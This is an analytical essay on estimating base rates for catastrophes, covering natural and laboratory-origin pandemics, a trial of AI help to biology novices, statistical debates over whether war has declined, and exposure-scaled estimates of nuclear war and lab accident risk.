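Until about 150 years ago, people understood almost nothing about what infectious diseases were or how they spread, according to the Center for Global Development's *New Age of Pandemics*. The University of Cambridge's *COVID-19 the long view* notes that before the twentieth century, even famines killed mostly through infection. Late Victorian Britain had one of the highest life expectancies in the world at the time, but every country today has a higher one. *The local importance of global infectious diseases* (Blazes, Riddle and Ryan, 2015) credits safe water, sanitation,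 antibiotics, vaccines and better nutrition with lengthening lives even in remote places.

These improvements have lowered deaths from familiar infections, but new infections are harder to counter. Many victims of the 1918 influenza died of bacterial pneumonia, which antibiotics can now treat, but antibiotics don't work against the influenza virus itself. Baker and colleagues find that deaths from respiratory and diarrheal infections have fallen over the past two decades, while deaths from emerging and re-emerging infections have persisted.

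Intensive care, which developed in the 1950s, can treat only as many patients as beds and staff allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it halves a severely ill patient's chance of death, but that hospitals have room for only one in ten such patients at the peak of a pandemic. Intensive care would then reduce deaths at the peak by only 5%. The benefit would be much larger in a slower or smaller outbreak, and much smaller in countries with few hospitals.

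Vaccines now arrive sooner. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* recounts that when the United States prepared for a possible influenza pandemic in 1976, its advisers noted that there had never been enough time to make a pandemic vaccine on a large scale. In 2020 the first tested COVID-19 vaccines came into use less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but the virus had already spread around the world by then. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to report on the uptick in zoonotic virus outbreaks* (2023) lists other changes since the pandemic, including more investment in RNA vaccines and more monitoring of wastewater, virus genomes and travel hubs. Better surveillance should reduce the number of outbreaks that grow large, but it also means more outbreaks are recorded, so the recorded number could rise even if the danger has fallen.

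Some medical and demographic changes have made people more vulnerable to infectious disease. After vaccination eliminated smallpox, countries stopped vaccinating against it. The same vaccine protects against monkeypox, so stopping may have allowed monkeypox to spread. Populations are also aging, and older immune systems contain infections less well. Aging might also make new pathogens more likely to emerge, though Baker and colleagues call this idea conjectural.

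The net change in expected deaths depends on numbers nobody knows well. Suppose spillovers have doubled since 1918 and each is 50% more likely to become a pandemic, so pandemics are three times as frequent. If medicine has cut deaths per infection by 80%, and pandemics infect the same share of the population as before, the expected share of people who die each year is 40% lower than in 1918. But if medicine has cut deaths per infection by only half, that share is 50% higher, although a count of pandemics would look the same in both cases.

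### Manheim's doubts about the natural record

In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the probability of extreme natural pandemics, with tens to hundreds of millions of deaths, is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. Some analysts have concluded that these pandemics must be rare because the record contains almost none, and that health security should therefore concentrate on artificial ones. Manheim rejects this as too confident. The earlier analyses used informal Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief about the rate and lowers it as years pass without an event. In his view, they overlooked selection bias in the historical data and the causes of "nonstationary risk", meaning risk that changes over time.

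Selection bias can arise because a society destroyed by disease leaves few records. The Center for Global Development describes how imported diseases led to complete social breakdown in the Amazon basin. These epidemics also illustrate non-stationarity, because they struck peoples who had never been exposed to the diseases of Europe and Africa, and no large population is so isolated today. Omitting them would understate past deaths, but using them in a forecast without adjustment would probably overstate the present danger.

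A changing hazard also shortens the useful record. Suppose 500 years of records contain no pandemic above some size. If conditions were the same throughout, the yearly rate is probably below about 0.6%. If only the 76 years since 1950 resemble the present, that upper limit rises to about 3.9%. The older centuries still provide some information, but deciding how much weight to give them requires judgment.

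Manheim's argument widens the range of plausible rates for natural pandemics but doesn't show that the true rate is high, since medicine could have pushed it well below its historical level. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason not to be confident that natural pandemics deserve little attention than it is to fear them more than artificial ones.

The record that bears on human extinction is far longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* starts from the fact that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been exp(−200,000/87,000), or about 10%. Much higher rates are hard to reconcile with our existence. But for most of that time people lived in small, scattered groups, so a single epidemic could not easily have reached them all.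 Manheim's concern about changing conditions therefore applies to this record too, although only a very large change would make natural extinction likely within a century.

### Laboratories as a source

For most of history there were no laboratories for a pathogen to escape from. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 led to deaths. Its definition of a leak is broad, and one of its main cases is a polio vaccine that an American company sold in 1955 with live virus still in it. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralyzed and killed 10.

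The true number of leaks is probably higher than 70, because governments and companies have reasons to hide them. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in 1979, killing at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later. However, some outbreaks on such lists may not have been leaks, because their origin is still uncertain.

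The most important case is the influenza pandemic of 1977. A strain that had disappeared 20 years earlier began to spread in northeastern China, then in the Soviet Union and around the world. It mostly affected people too young to have been exposed to it before. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that its genes were almost identical to those of viruses from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes between people, so a strain that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have looked quite different, and this one had very probably been frozen for most of that time.

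Researchers still disagree about how the virus got out. The two main explanations are a laboratory accident and a trial of a live vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues think it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet facility had thawed an old virus for vaccine work after the American influenza scare of 1976. If so, preparing for a pandemic helped cause one. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied any accident. In 2006 a paper proposed that migratory birds had carried the virus from Siberian lakes, but critics later showed that the paper's lake samples contained a laboratory strain. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* gives human negligence as the likely cause, while *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that nobody has confirmed the laboratory theories. The genetic evidence makes a purely natural return hard to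 believe, but it cannot distinguish an accident from a vaccine trial, either of which would mean that the pandemic started with research.

How the 1977 influenza pandemic is classified changes both rates. There have been five influenza pandemics since 1900, including 1977, or about 4% a year. Moving 1977 to a separate class leaves four natural pandemics, or about 3.2% a year. The separate class has one event in the 93 years since scientists first isolated a human influenza virus, or 1.1% a year, with a 95% range from about 0.03% to 6%. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed. If it came from a laboratory, the separate class would have two events, one of them among the deadliest pandemics of the past century.

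An average over 93 years also does not reflect the growth in laboratory work. The world had a handful of maximum-containment laboratories in 1980 and now has more than fifty. The number of these laboratories is a poor measure of exposure by itself, however, because they are supposed to be the safest and the 1955 and 1977 incidents probably both involved vaccine work. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity* describes a 2005 accident in which a supplier sent laboratories in 18 countries routine test kits containing an influenza strain that had not circulated since 1968. Health authorities had the samples destroyed, and no outbreak followed.

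No known pandemic began as a deliberate attack. Made-to-order DNA cost several dollars per base pair around 2000 and now costs less than ten cents. This makes vaccine research cheaper, but it could also help someone trying to cause harm. The effect of the lower price on the chance of an attack is inferred rather than measured.

### Whether AI helps novices

AI might widen access to biological skills, since a chatbot can answer questions that a beginner would otherwise have to ask an expert. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off, while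 the rest could use only the internet. Neither group received scientific instructions or human help.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but that difference could also be due to chance. AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

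The trial provides little evidence that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary beginner into a capable virologist. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But models have improved quickly since then, and a malicious user might have more training, more time or a team. The estimate of 1.4 also applies to success at a laboratory task, while the risk of a pandemic depends on how many people would try and what they would do if they succeeded. Estimates of AI's effect on that risk therefore still rely heavily on expert forecasts.

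### Multiplying an old rate or adding a new one

An adjustment factor can correct an old rate when the same process continues under new conditions. If animals carry twice as many dangerous infections into contact with people, it makes sense to double the natural spillover rate. Laboratory pandemics come from a different process, so they need their own term:

λ(now) = a × λ(natural, past) + λ(accident) + λ(deliberate)

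Here *a* is the adjustment factor for natural pandemics. A source that has caused no past pandemics has a base rate of zero, which stays zero whatever factor it is multiplied by. An estimator could instead raise the natural rate to account for pandemics that start in laboratories, but the right increase depends on the size of pandemic being estimated. The yearly rates below are invented.

| Pandemics that kill at least | Natural | Laboratory | Total | Factor needed on the natural rate |
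|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| 100 million people | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 1 billion people | 0.005% | 0.045% | 0.05% | 10 |

No single factor works for all three rows, and calculating any of the factors requires first estimating the laboratory rate. A multiplied rate would also misstate the effect of policies such as better farm hygiene, which might halve the natural rate but would not prevent laboratory accidents. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases and laboratory leaks* therefore treats natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as separate sources.

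The added risk from engineered pandemics can easily make up most of the total. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. Halving the natural risk would reduce the sum only from 2.05% to 2.025%. The paper warns that these answers were probably very subjective. Humanity's 200,000-year survival record provides a rough check on the natural estimate, since a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% from 2008 to 2100, but it can't be used to check the engineered estimate because for nearly all of that history nobody could have engineered a pathogen.

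## Whether the record of wars can show that the hazard changed

There has been only one nuclear war, which is too few to reveal a trend, but wars in general are common enough to test. Researchers have long argued over whether they became rarer or smaller after the Second World War. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the postwar period the "long peace", mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other. If the record showed how much the hazard fell, estimators could use a measured adjustment factor instead of a judgment, at least for conventional war.

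### Comparing history with simulated histories

The usual test assumes that the hazard did not change. A researcher fits a stationary model to the record, uses it to simulate many histories, and counts how many are at least as peaceful as the real one. If fewer than 5% are, the researcher conventionally rejects the assumption of no change.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset ran this test in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using 95 wars from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began in the 117 years before 1940, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began in the next 64 years, or one every 12.8.

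For each simulated history, Clauset kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62% of the histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. Clauset also found that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

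The 62% includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. A quiet stretch is less likely in a period chosen beforehand. If 24 large wars fell at random across the whole record, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years is about 10%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 10% is the better figure if the Second World War was an obvious dividing line all along, and the 62% is better if people chose it because the years that followed turned out to be quiet.

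The record is compatible with no change in the rate of large wars, but also with a very large fall. The counts are so small that the 95% range for the later rate runs from about one-seventh of the earlier rate to about a third above it. Clauset's conclusion that any change cannot have been dramatic therefore seems too strong.

### Why long quiet periods are common

War sizes have a heavy tail, which means that enormous wars are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would make them. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, about 600 times the number that makes a war "large" in Clauset's test. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, sizes fit a power law:

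probability of size x ∝ x^(−1.53)

With this exponent, raising the size threshold tenfold makes wars above it only about 3.4 times as rare. The theoretical average is infinite, so the average of a real series never settles and can drift down for decades before jumping. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily mistake them for a decline in height.

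Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, give a more relevant example. In their data, two of the 362 wars between 1816 and 1945, or about 0.6%, were at least as large as the First World War. If each new war has a 0.6% chance of growing that large, the chance that none of 200 wars will do so is about 30%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is 98%. Seeing 200 wars without one that large would therefore favor the lower risk by only about three to one, even though it is one-sixtieth of the higher one.

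Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who did much to bring heavy tails into this debate, analysed 565 wars over about two thousand years and found no evidence of change. They concluded that claims of a falling risk had no scientific basis. Spagat and van Weezel object that Cirillo and Taleb did not release their data, and that a test of the whole record can miss a recent change. They imagine a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65. The expected number of heads over all 565 flips is only about one standard deviation below a fair coin's, so few people would notice anything wrong, but over the last 65 flips alone it is more than three standard deviations below. The objection weakens the claim that nothing changed, but not Cirillo and Taleb's warning against reading too much into a quiet period.

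The political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared the power laws for wars before and after 1945 and could not tell their slopes apart. Spagat and van Weezel made a similar comparison and got exponents of 1.54 and 1.55. This is evidence that the mix of medium and huge wars stayed much the same, but the slopes do not measure how often wars begin.

### Letting the data choose the date

Instead of testing a date chosen in advance, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for changepoints, dates at which the statistical behavior of the series shifts. Their algorithm puts the wars in order of starting date, cuts the list into segments, and looks for the cuts that minimize

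misfit within the segments + penalty for the number of cuts

More cuts always improve the fit, so without the penalty the algorithm would cut around every unusual war. Fagan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated power-law data, where they knew the right answer. They then combined two versions of the penalty with different weaknesses, and had most confidence in changepoints that both found.

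An earlier version of Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found two changes in the raw Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, one just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Other versions of the data suggested changes around the 1830s and in 1994. These dates are rough. In a trial with 600 simulated wars and one true change, only about a third of the changepoints found by the best version of the method were within eight wars of the true one. The 2020 journal paper describes the changes by broad periods rather than single years.

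Finding two changes makes the long peace look less like a new era. The years from about 1910 to 1950 were exceptionally violent, so the later fall may partly have been a return to earlier conditions. Comparing the present with those 40 years gives a larger fall than comparing it with the full two centuries. The method also uses only the order and sizes of wars, so it can't detect a change in how often they start.

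Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same list of interstate wars as Clauset but modeled all their sizes instead of focusing on the largest. In slides for a talk at the University of Oslo, Hjort gives the probability that a war kills at most z people in battle as follows, with κ here replacing one of the original symbols:

P(Z ≤ z) = [((z − 1000)/μ)^θ / (1 + ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ)]^κ

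The parameter μ sets the overall scale of wars, θ determines how quickly the largest become rare, and κ adjusts the shape of the distribution among smaller wars. The most likely changepoint was 1950. According to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, the same statisticians had earlier estimated 1965. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the changepoint could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

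Modeling every war gives the test more data than Clauset's 24 large wars do, but most of the extra data concerns smaller wars, which can become less deadly without any change in the chance of a world war. Nygård told Apollon that a third world war with 150 million deaths was still possible in principle.

### Which wars the data include

The strongest evidence of a decline comes from a different list of wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel analyzed the 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 in the Project Mars database. From 1800 to 1950, about 1.34 new wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the following 61 years, but only 49 did, or 0.80 a year, a fall of 40%. If wars had continued to follow a Poisson process at the earlier rate, the chance of 49 or fewer would be below 1 in 10,000.

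They also used Bayesian methods to estimate the probability of a decline. They began with a range of plausible rates centered on the average for 1800 to 1950, then updated it with the wars that followed. A rate drawn at random from the updated range was lower than one drawn from the original range 91% of the time. When they centered the original range on the average for 1900 to 1950, the figure fell to 79%, because wars had begun less often in those years than in the nineteenth century.

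The evidence of a decline gets weaker as wars get larger. For the half of wars with more than 4,178 deaths in action, the rate fell by about 29%, and the chance of seeing so few wars if the rate had not changed was a little over 3%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the test treats the earlier rate as known exactly. Allowing for chance in both periods raises it to about 6%, though the result for all wars remains strong. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars, which matter most for estimates of catastrophe.

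Clauset's data, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, differs most from Project Mars over the nineteenth century. Spagat and colleagues explain that the list includes a war from that period only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and China appears to be at peace until 1884, despite the Opium Wars. Project Mars drops the recognition rule and starts in 1800, so it also includes the Napoleonic Wars. War appears to have become more frequent in the Correlates of War list, where wars began about half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, but less frequent in Project Mars, where they began nearly twice as often.

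Project Mars seems the better guide to how often organized armies fought, because it includes wars whether or not a European government recognized both sides. Its advantage is less clear for wars between states, because it mixes them with large civil wars. Clauset argues against combining the two, since civil wars have different causes and a different distribution of sizes. Clauset's list ends in 2003 and Project Mars in 2011, so both miss the war in Ukraine. By March 2023, Spagat and colleagues had judged that this war was almost certainly among the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but that one such war could not reverse the overall pattern.

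### Dividing deaths by world population

Researchers also disagree about whether to measure wars by deaths or by deaths as a share of world population. van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, compared the two measures using 570 wars, including civil wars, from 1816 to 2007. For each possible turning point, van Weezel estimated the probability that the share of wars above various sizes was lower afterward than before. With raw battle deaths, the average probability never exceeded 0.37. With deaths divided by world population, it exceeded 0.66 for turning points from 1940 on, and 1947 was the most likely turning point.

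Spagat and van Weezel also found that dividing deaths by population was essential. They changed four of Clauset's choices in turn, dividing by population, moving the line between periods from 1945 to 1950, adding civil wars, and switching datasets. Only the switch of datasets made little difference. With population-adjusted deaths and all wars included, a break at 1945 was never significant at the 5% level, but a break at 1950 often was, and for some war sizes it was significant at the 1% level. Moving the line to 1950 puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, two of the largest wars on record, in the earlier period.

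Dividing battle deaths by world population has a large effect because the population has grown about eightfold since 1816. The Second World War killed 781 people in battle for every 100,000 alive. A war today would have to kill about 65 million people in battle to match that rate. If wars had kept killing the same number of people in battle, dividing by population would still make them appear to shrink.

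Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because this assumes that every person adds equally to the world's violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He finds little evidence that real wars grow in proportion to population. Braumoeller objects that a war with a million deaths is just as much a disaster in a world of nine billion people as in one of five billion. Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states, so this too can create an apparent decline.

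Spagat and van Weezel reply that they want to know how likely an average person is to die in a war, and dividing by population is correct for that question. Dividing by population also makes sense if a catastrophe is defined as the death of some fraction of humanity, such as a tenth. If it is defined by a fixed number of deaths, such as 100 million, an estimator should use raw death counts. But a fall in deaths per person is not enough to show that wars have become less frequent, or that governments have become less willing to start or escalate them, because population growth alone can lower that figure.

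### How wars become large

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Each additional year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that yearly deaths would roughly double and about a 1% risk that they would rise at least tenfold. A war that lasts five more years therefore has about a 5% chance of at least one tenfold jump.

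Repeated multiplication of this kind produces a heavy tail because a few wars escalate several times while most do not. Clauset and colleagues got too few large wars when they simulated wars without escalation, but adding it made their simulations closely match the sizes of interstate wars since 1823. Very large civil wars tended to wind down, but large wars between states remained as likely to escalate further as to subside.

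The evidence on interstate wars is thin, because only 18 in the yearly data lasted more than a year. The simulations therefore used the escalation pattern of civil wars but started interstate wars at 20 times the size, and the best-fitting version let them escalate twice a year. Other combinations might have fitted equally well. The yearly data begin in 1946, so the study also can't compare escalation before and after the Second World War. It does suggest that the process that produces huge wars has continued during the long peace. If so, the absence of a world war since 1945 would be weak evidence that one has become less likely.

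### How much evidence a quiet period provides

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. Suppose the rate of large wars halved in 1940. Even if researchers knew the earlier rate exactly, a test at the 5% level on the next 64 years would detect the change only about 40% of the time. Spagat and colleagues found similar limits in their own data, where they had less than an even chance of detecting a 30% slowdown for wars above the median size. These tests would therefore often show "no significant change" even if the hazard had fallen substantially.

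The problem is much worse for nuclear war. Suppose that the risk was 1% a year and someone wants to know whether it has fallen to 0.5%. The chance of t years without a war is exp(−0.01t) at the higher rate and exp(−0.005t) at the lower one. Dividing the second by the first gives exp(0.005t), which measures how strongly a quiet period favors the lower rate. Setting this equal to 20 gives

t = ln(20)/0.005 ≈ 600 years

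Someone who began with even odds would need about 600 years without a nuclear war to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the risk had halved. In general, the time needed is ln(20) divided by the difference between the two yearly rates.

| Possible fall in the yearly rate | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Odds after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 599 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 333 | 2.1 to 1 |
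| 1% to zero | 300 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5% to 0.5% | 67 | 38 to 1 |

The 81 years since 1945 are barely enough to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. They are much more informative about high rates, as the last row shows, but many disagreements between estimators are about rates of 1% or less.

A rise in risk is even harder to confirm. If Gross is right that the annual risk has doubled from 1% to 2%, and the doubling happened ten years ago, there was still an 82% chance of no nuclear war since then. Ten years without one would count slightly against the doubling, by odds of about 1.1 to 1, even though the doubling was real, and the record could favor the higher rate only if a nuclear war had occurred.

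### From conventional to nuclear war

Even a proven decline in conventional war would not show how much to adjust the estimated risk of nuclear war. Fewer conventional wars would probably mean fewer crises, but each crisis could be just as likely to turn nuclear, or more likely, and the resulting war could be just as deadly.

Opposite regional trends can also cancel out in a worldwide total of wars. Clauset suggests that peace among the European powers may have offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the total roughly constant. Relations between the nuclear powers matter more for nuclear risk than this total does.

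The cause of a decline in war also affects what it implies for nuclear risk. Spagat and colleagues think both sides learned from the Korean War that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very risky. They draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the idea of a limited war took hold only after Korea. If leaders have kept that lesson, nuclear risk should be lower as well. But the Korean War also came close to becoming a nuclear war. If later leaders held back mainly because they feared nuclear retaliation, large wars became rarer because of weapons that would make the next one far deadlier.

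Battle deaths are a poor measure of that danger. Project Mars records roughly 100,000 deaths in action for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, although historians think tens of millions of people died. Most victims of a nuclear war would also be civilians. A crisis can also bring the world close to nuclear war with too little fighting to enter the data, which is why none of these lists of wars includes the Cuban missile crisis.

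## Reweighting and rescaling past frequencies

The record can't show how far the nuclear hazard has changed, so an estimator who believes it has changed must adjust the base rate by other means. The simplest is to ignore the years that least resemble the present. Another is to multiply the old rate by the growth in exposure, such as the increase in the number of states that could fight a nuclear war. Both calculations are simple, but each needs an input that a count of past wars does not supply.

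### Dropping old years

Starting the count at the first Soviet test in 1949 or at the end of the Cold War in 1991 excludes 1945, which is a poor guide to the present. But there has been no nuclear war since either date, so the count alone gives a rate of zero, which hardly anyone believes.

Statisticians often deal with this by using a Jeffreys prior, a starting belief about the rate that Harold Jeffreys designed to be the same whether one describes a process by its yearly rate or by the average wait between events. For a Poisson process, using it amounts to adding half an event to the count:

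estimated rate = (events + 0.5) / years

| Years counted | Nuclear wars | Estimated yearly rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 2026 (81 years) | 1 | 1.9% | 0.13% to 5.8% |
| 1949 to 2026 (77 years) | 0 | 0.65% | 0.0006% to 3.3% |
| 1991 to 2026 (35 years) | 0 | 1.4% | 0.001% to 7.2% |

Dropping the first four years cuts the estimate by about two-thirds, because they contain the only nuclear war. Dropping the next 42 years as well more than doubles it, to 1.4%, although they contain none. The numerator in both later periods is just the half event from the prior, and the shorter period divides it by fewer years. The 1.4% is higher only because the period most like the present has less data and so depends more on the prior. It is not evidence that the world became more dangerous after the Cold War. A prior worth a whole event, which some statisticians prefer, would double both later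 estimates.

An estimator could instead keep the Cold War years but give them less weight. If each year from 1949 to 1991 counts as half a year, the record is 56 years long and the estimate is 0.89%. But years that were different don't always deserve less weight. If the Cold War was twice as dangerous as the present, each of its years without a nuclear war is as reassuring as two such years today, so the 42 years should count as 84, and the estimate falls to 0.42%. Counting them as half makes sense only if the Cold War was half as dangerous as the present, or as a rough allowance for not knowing how the two periods compare. To choose the right weight, the estimator would already need to know how much the hazard has changed, which is what they were trying to find out.

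Gradual discounting has the same problem. The first column of the table below gives the half-life, which is the number of years it takes for a past year's weight to halve.

| Half-life | Weight of the 1945 war | Total weight, in years | Rate from the count alone | Rate with half an event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no discounting | 1 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 40 years | 0.25 | 44 | 0.56% | 1.7% |
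| 20 years | 0.06 | 27 | 0.22% | 2.1% |
| 10 years | 0.004 | 14 | 0.03% | 3.5% |

Discounting past years faster pushes the rate estimated from the count alone toward zero, because the one war is given less weight. If half an event is added to the count as a prior, faster discounting eventually raises the estimated rate, because the effective length of the record shrinks while the added half event stays the same. With a half-life of ten years, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

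### Scaling by exposure

Exposure scaling keeps the old record and corrects it for growth in the opportunities for an event:

present rate = past rate × present exposure / past exposure

For nuclear war, one might count the nuclear-armed states. There were two in 1949 and there are nine now, 4.5 times as many. Or one might count the pairs of states that could fight each other. With n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs has grown from one to 36. A third option is to count only hostile pairs. A plausible list today has five: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with China and Pakistan.

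The 0.65% annual rate is an average over 77 years in which the number of nuclear states kept rising, so the past exposure in the formula has to be the average over the same years. Multiplying 0.65% by 36 wrongly treats it as the rate for a world with two nuclear states. The result is 23% a year. There have been nine nuclear states for about 20 years, and at that rate the chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war would be under 1%. The world had only two nuclear states for three years, from 1949 to 1952, which is far too short a period to yield a base rate of its own.

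The next table uses the dates of first tests, except for Israel, where it uses the common estimate of 1967. It also treats the Soviet Union and China as hostile to each other from 1964 to 1989.

| Exposure | In 1949 | Average, 1949 to 2026 | Now | Now / average | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states | 2 | 6.7 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.87% |
| All pairs | 1 | 21 | 36 | 1.7 | 1.1% |
| Hostile pairs | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.95% |

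Choosing a row means choosing a theory of how nuclear wars start. Counting states fits Sagan's view that each new nuclear power adds an organization that can make mistakes. Counting all pairs treats Britain and France as just as likely to fight as India and Pakistan. Counting hostile pairs assumes that wars grow out of standing rivalries, and it requires deciding which rivalries qualify. An estimator who mainly feared accidental detonations might count warheads, which would lower the rate because there are far fewer than in 1986. If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, a new nuclear state could reduce the number of wars, and none of these measures would be suitable. Dividing war deaths by world population involves a similar choice, with people as the exposure.

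Little research exists to settle the matter. In their literature review, Baum and colleagues found only two papers that model how the spread of nuclear weapons affects the probability of nuclear war, both by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito.

The three adjusted rates differ by much less than the uncertainty that comes from having observed no events. The choice of exposure measure matters more for predictions. If a tenth country acquired nuclear weapons, the hazard would rise by 11% if it is proportional to the number of nuclear states and by 25% if it is proportional to the number of pairs of them. If it is proportional to the number of hostile pairs, it would rise by 40% for a new nuclear state with two nuclear-armed enemies and not at all for one with none.

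### Accidents per laboratory-year

There are more data for exposure scaling in laboratories, where staff infections are common enough to count. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used it to estimate the risk of experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Most such work takes place at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest level of containment, or in enhanced versions of it. US laboratories that handled the most dangerous pathogens reported four infections at this level from 2004 to 2010. An average of 292 laboratories operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years and an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, and got a pandemic risk of 0.01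 to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, scaled the same 0.2% up to a whole field of research. If p is the chance of an escape from one laboratory in one year, then for N laboratories over Y years

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y)

At this rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. Klotz and Sylvester point out that the 0.2% is too low, because the four infections all come from BSL-3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels. They asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the number of BSL-3 laboratories but did not get it. If half of the 292 laboratories were BSL-3, the rate would be 0.4%.

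Four infections are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since chance alone makes them compatible with rates from about 0.05 to 0.5%. The choice of what to count makes an even larger difference. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of releases and 11 infections at all safety levels over the same seven years, and none of the infections involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had permission to work with these pathogens, or about 70,000 worker-years in total.

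| What counts as an event | Number | Per laboratory-year | Per approved worker-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported release | 639 | 31% | 0.9% |
| Infection at any safety level | 11 | 0.5% | 0.016% |
| Infection in a BSL-3 laboratory | 4 | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| Infection with a virus | 0 | below 0.15% | below 0.004% |

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a second record, from the BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. That is more than 150 times the rate per approved worker, probably in part because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the yearly chance of an infection is 0.06% if exposure is measured in approved workers, 0.2% if it is measured in laboratories and about 9% if it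 is measured in hours of work. Hours seem the best measure, since workers are at risk of a laboratory accident only while they are in the laboratory, but few institutions publish them.

### From 0.2% a year to once in 33 billion years

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had made a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between ferrets, reached a very different answer from the same CDC data. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) counted only infections with viruses and measured exposure by the number of approved workers, which gave a rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. He then lowered his risk estimate for each safeguard in his laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to each step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

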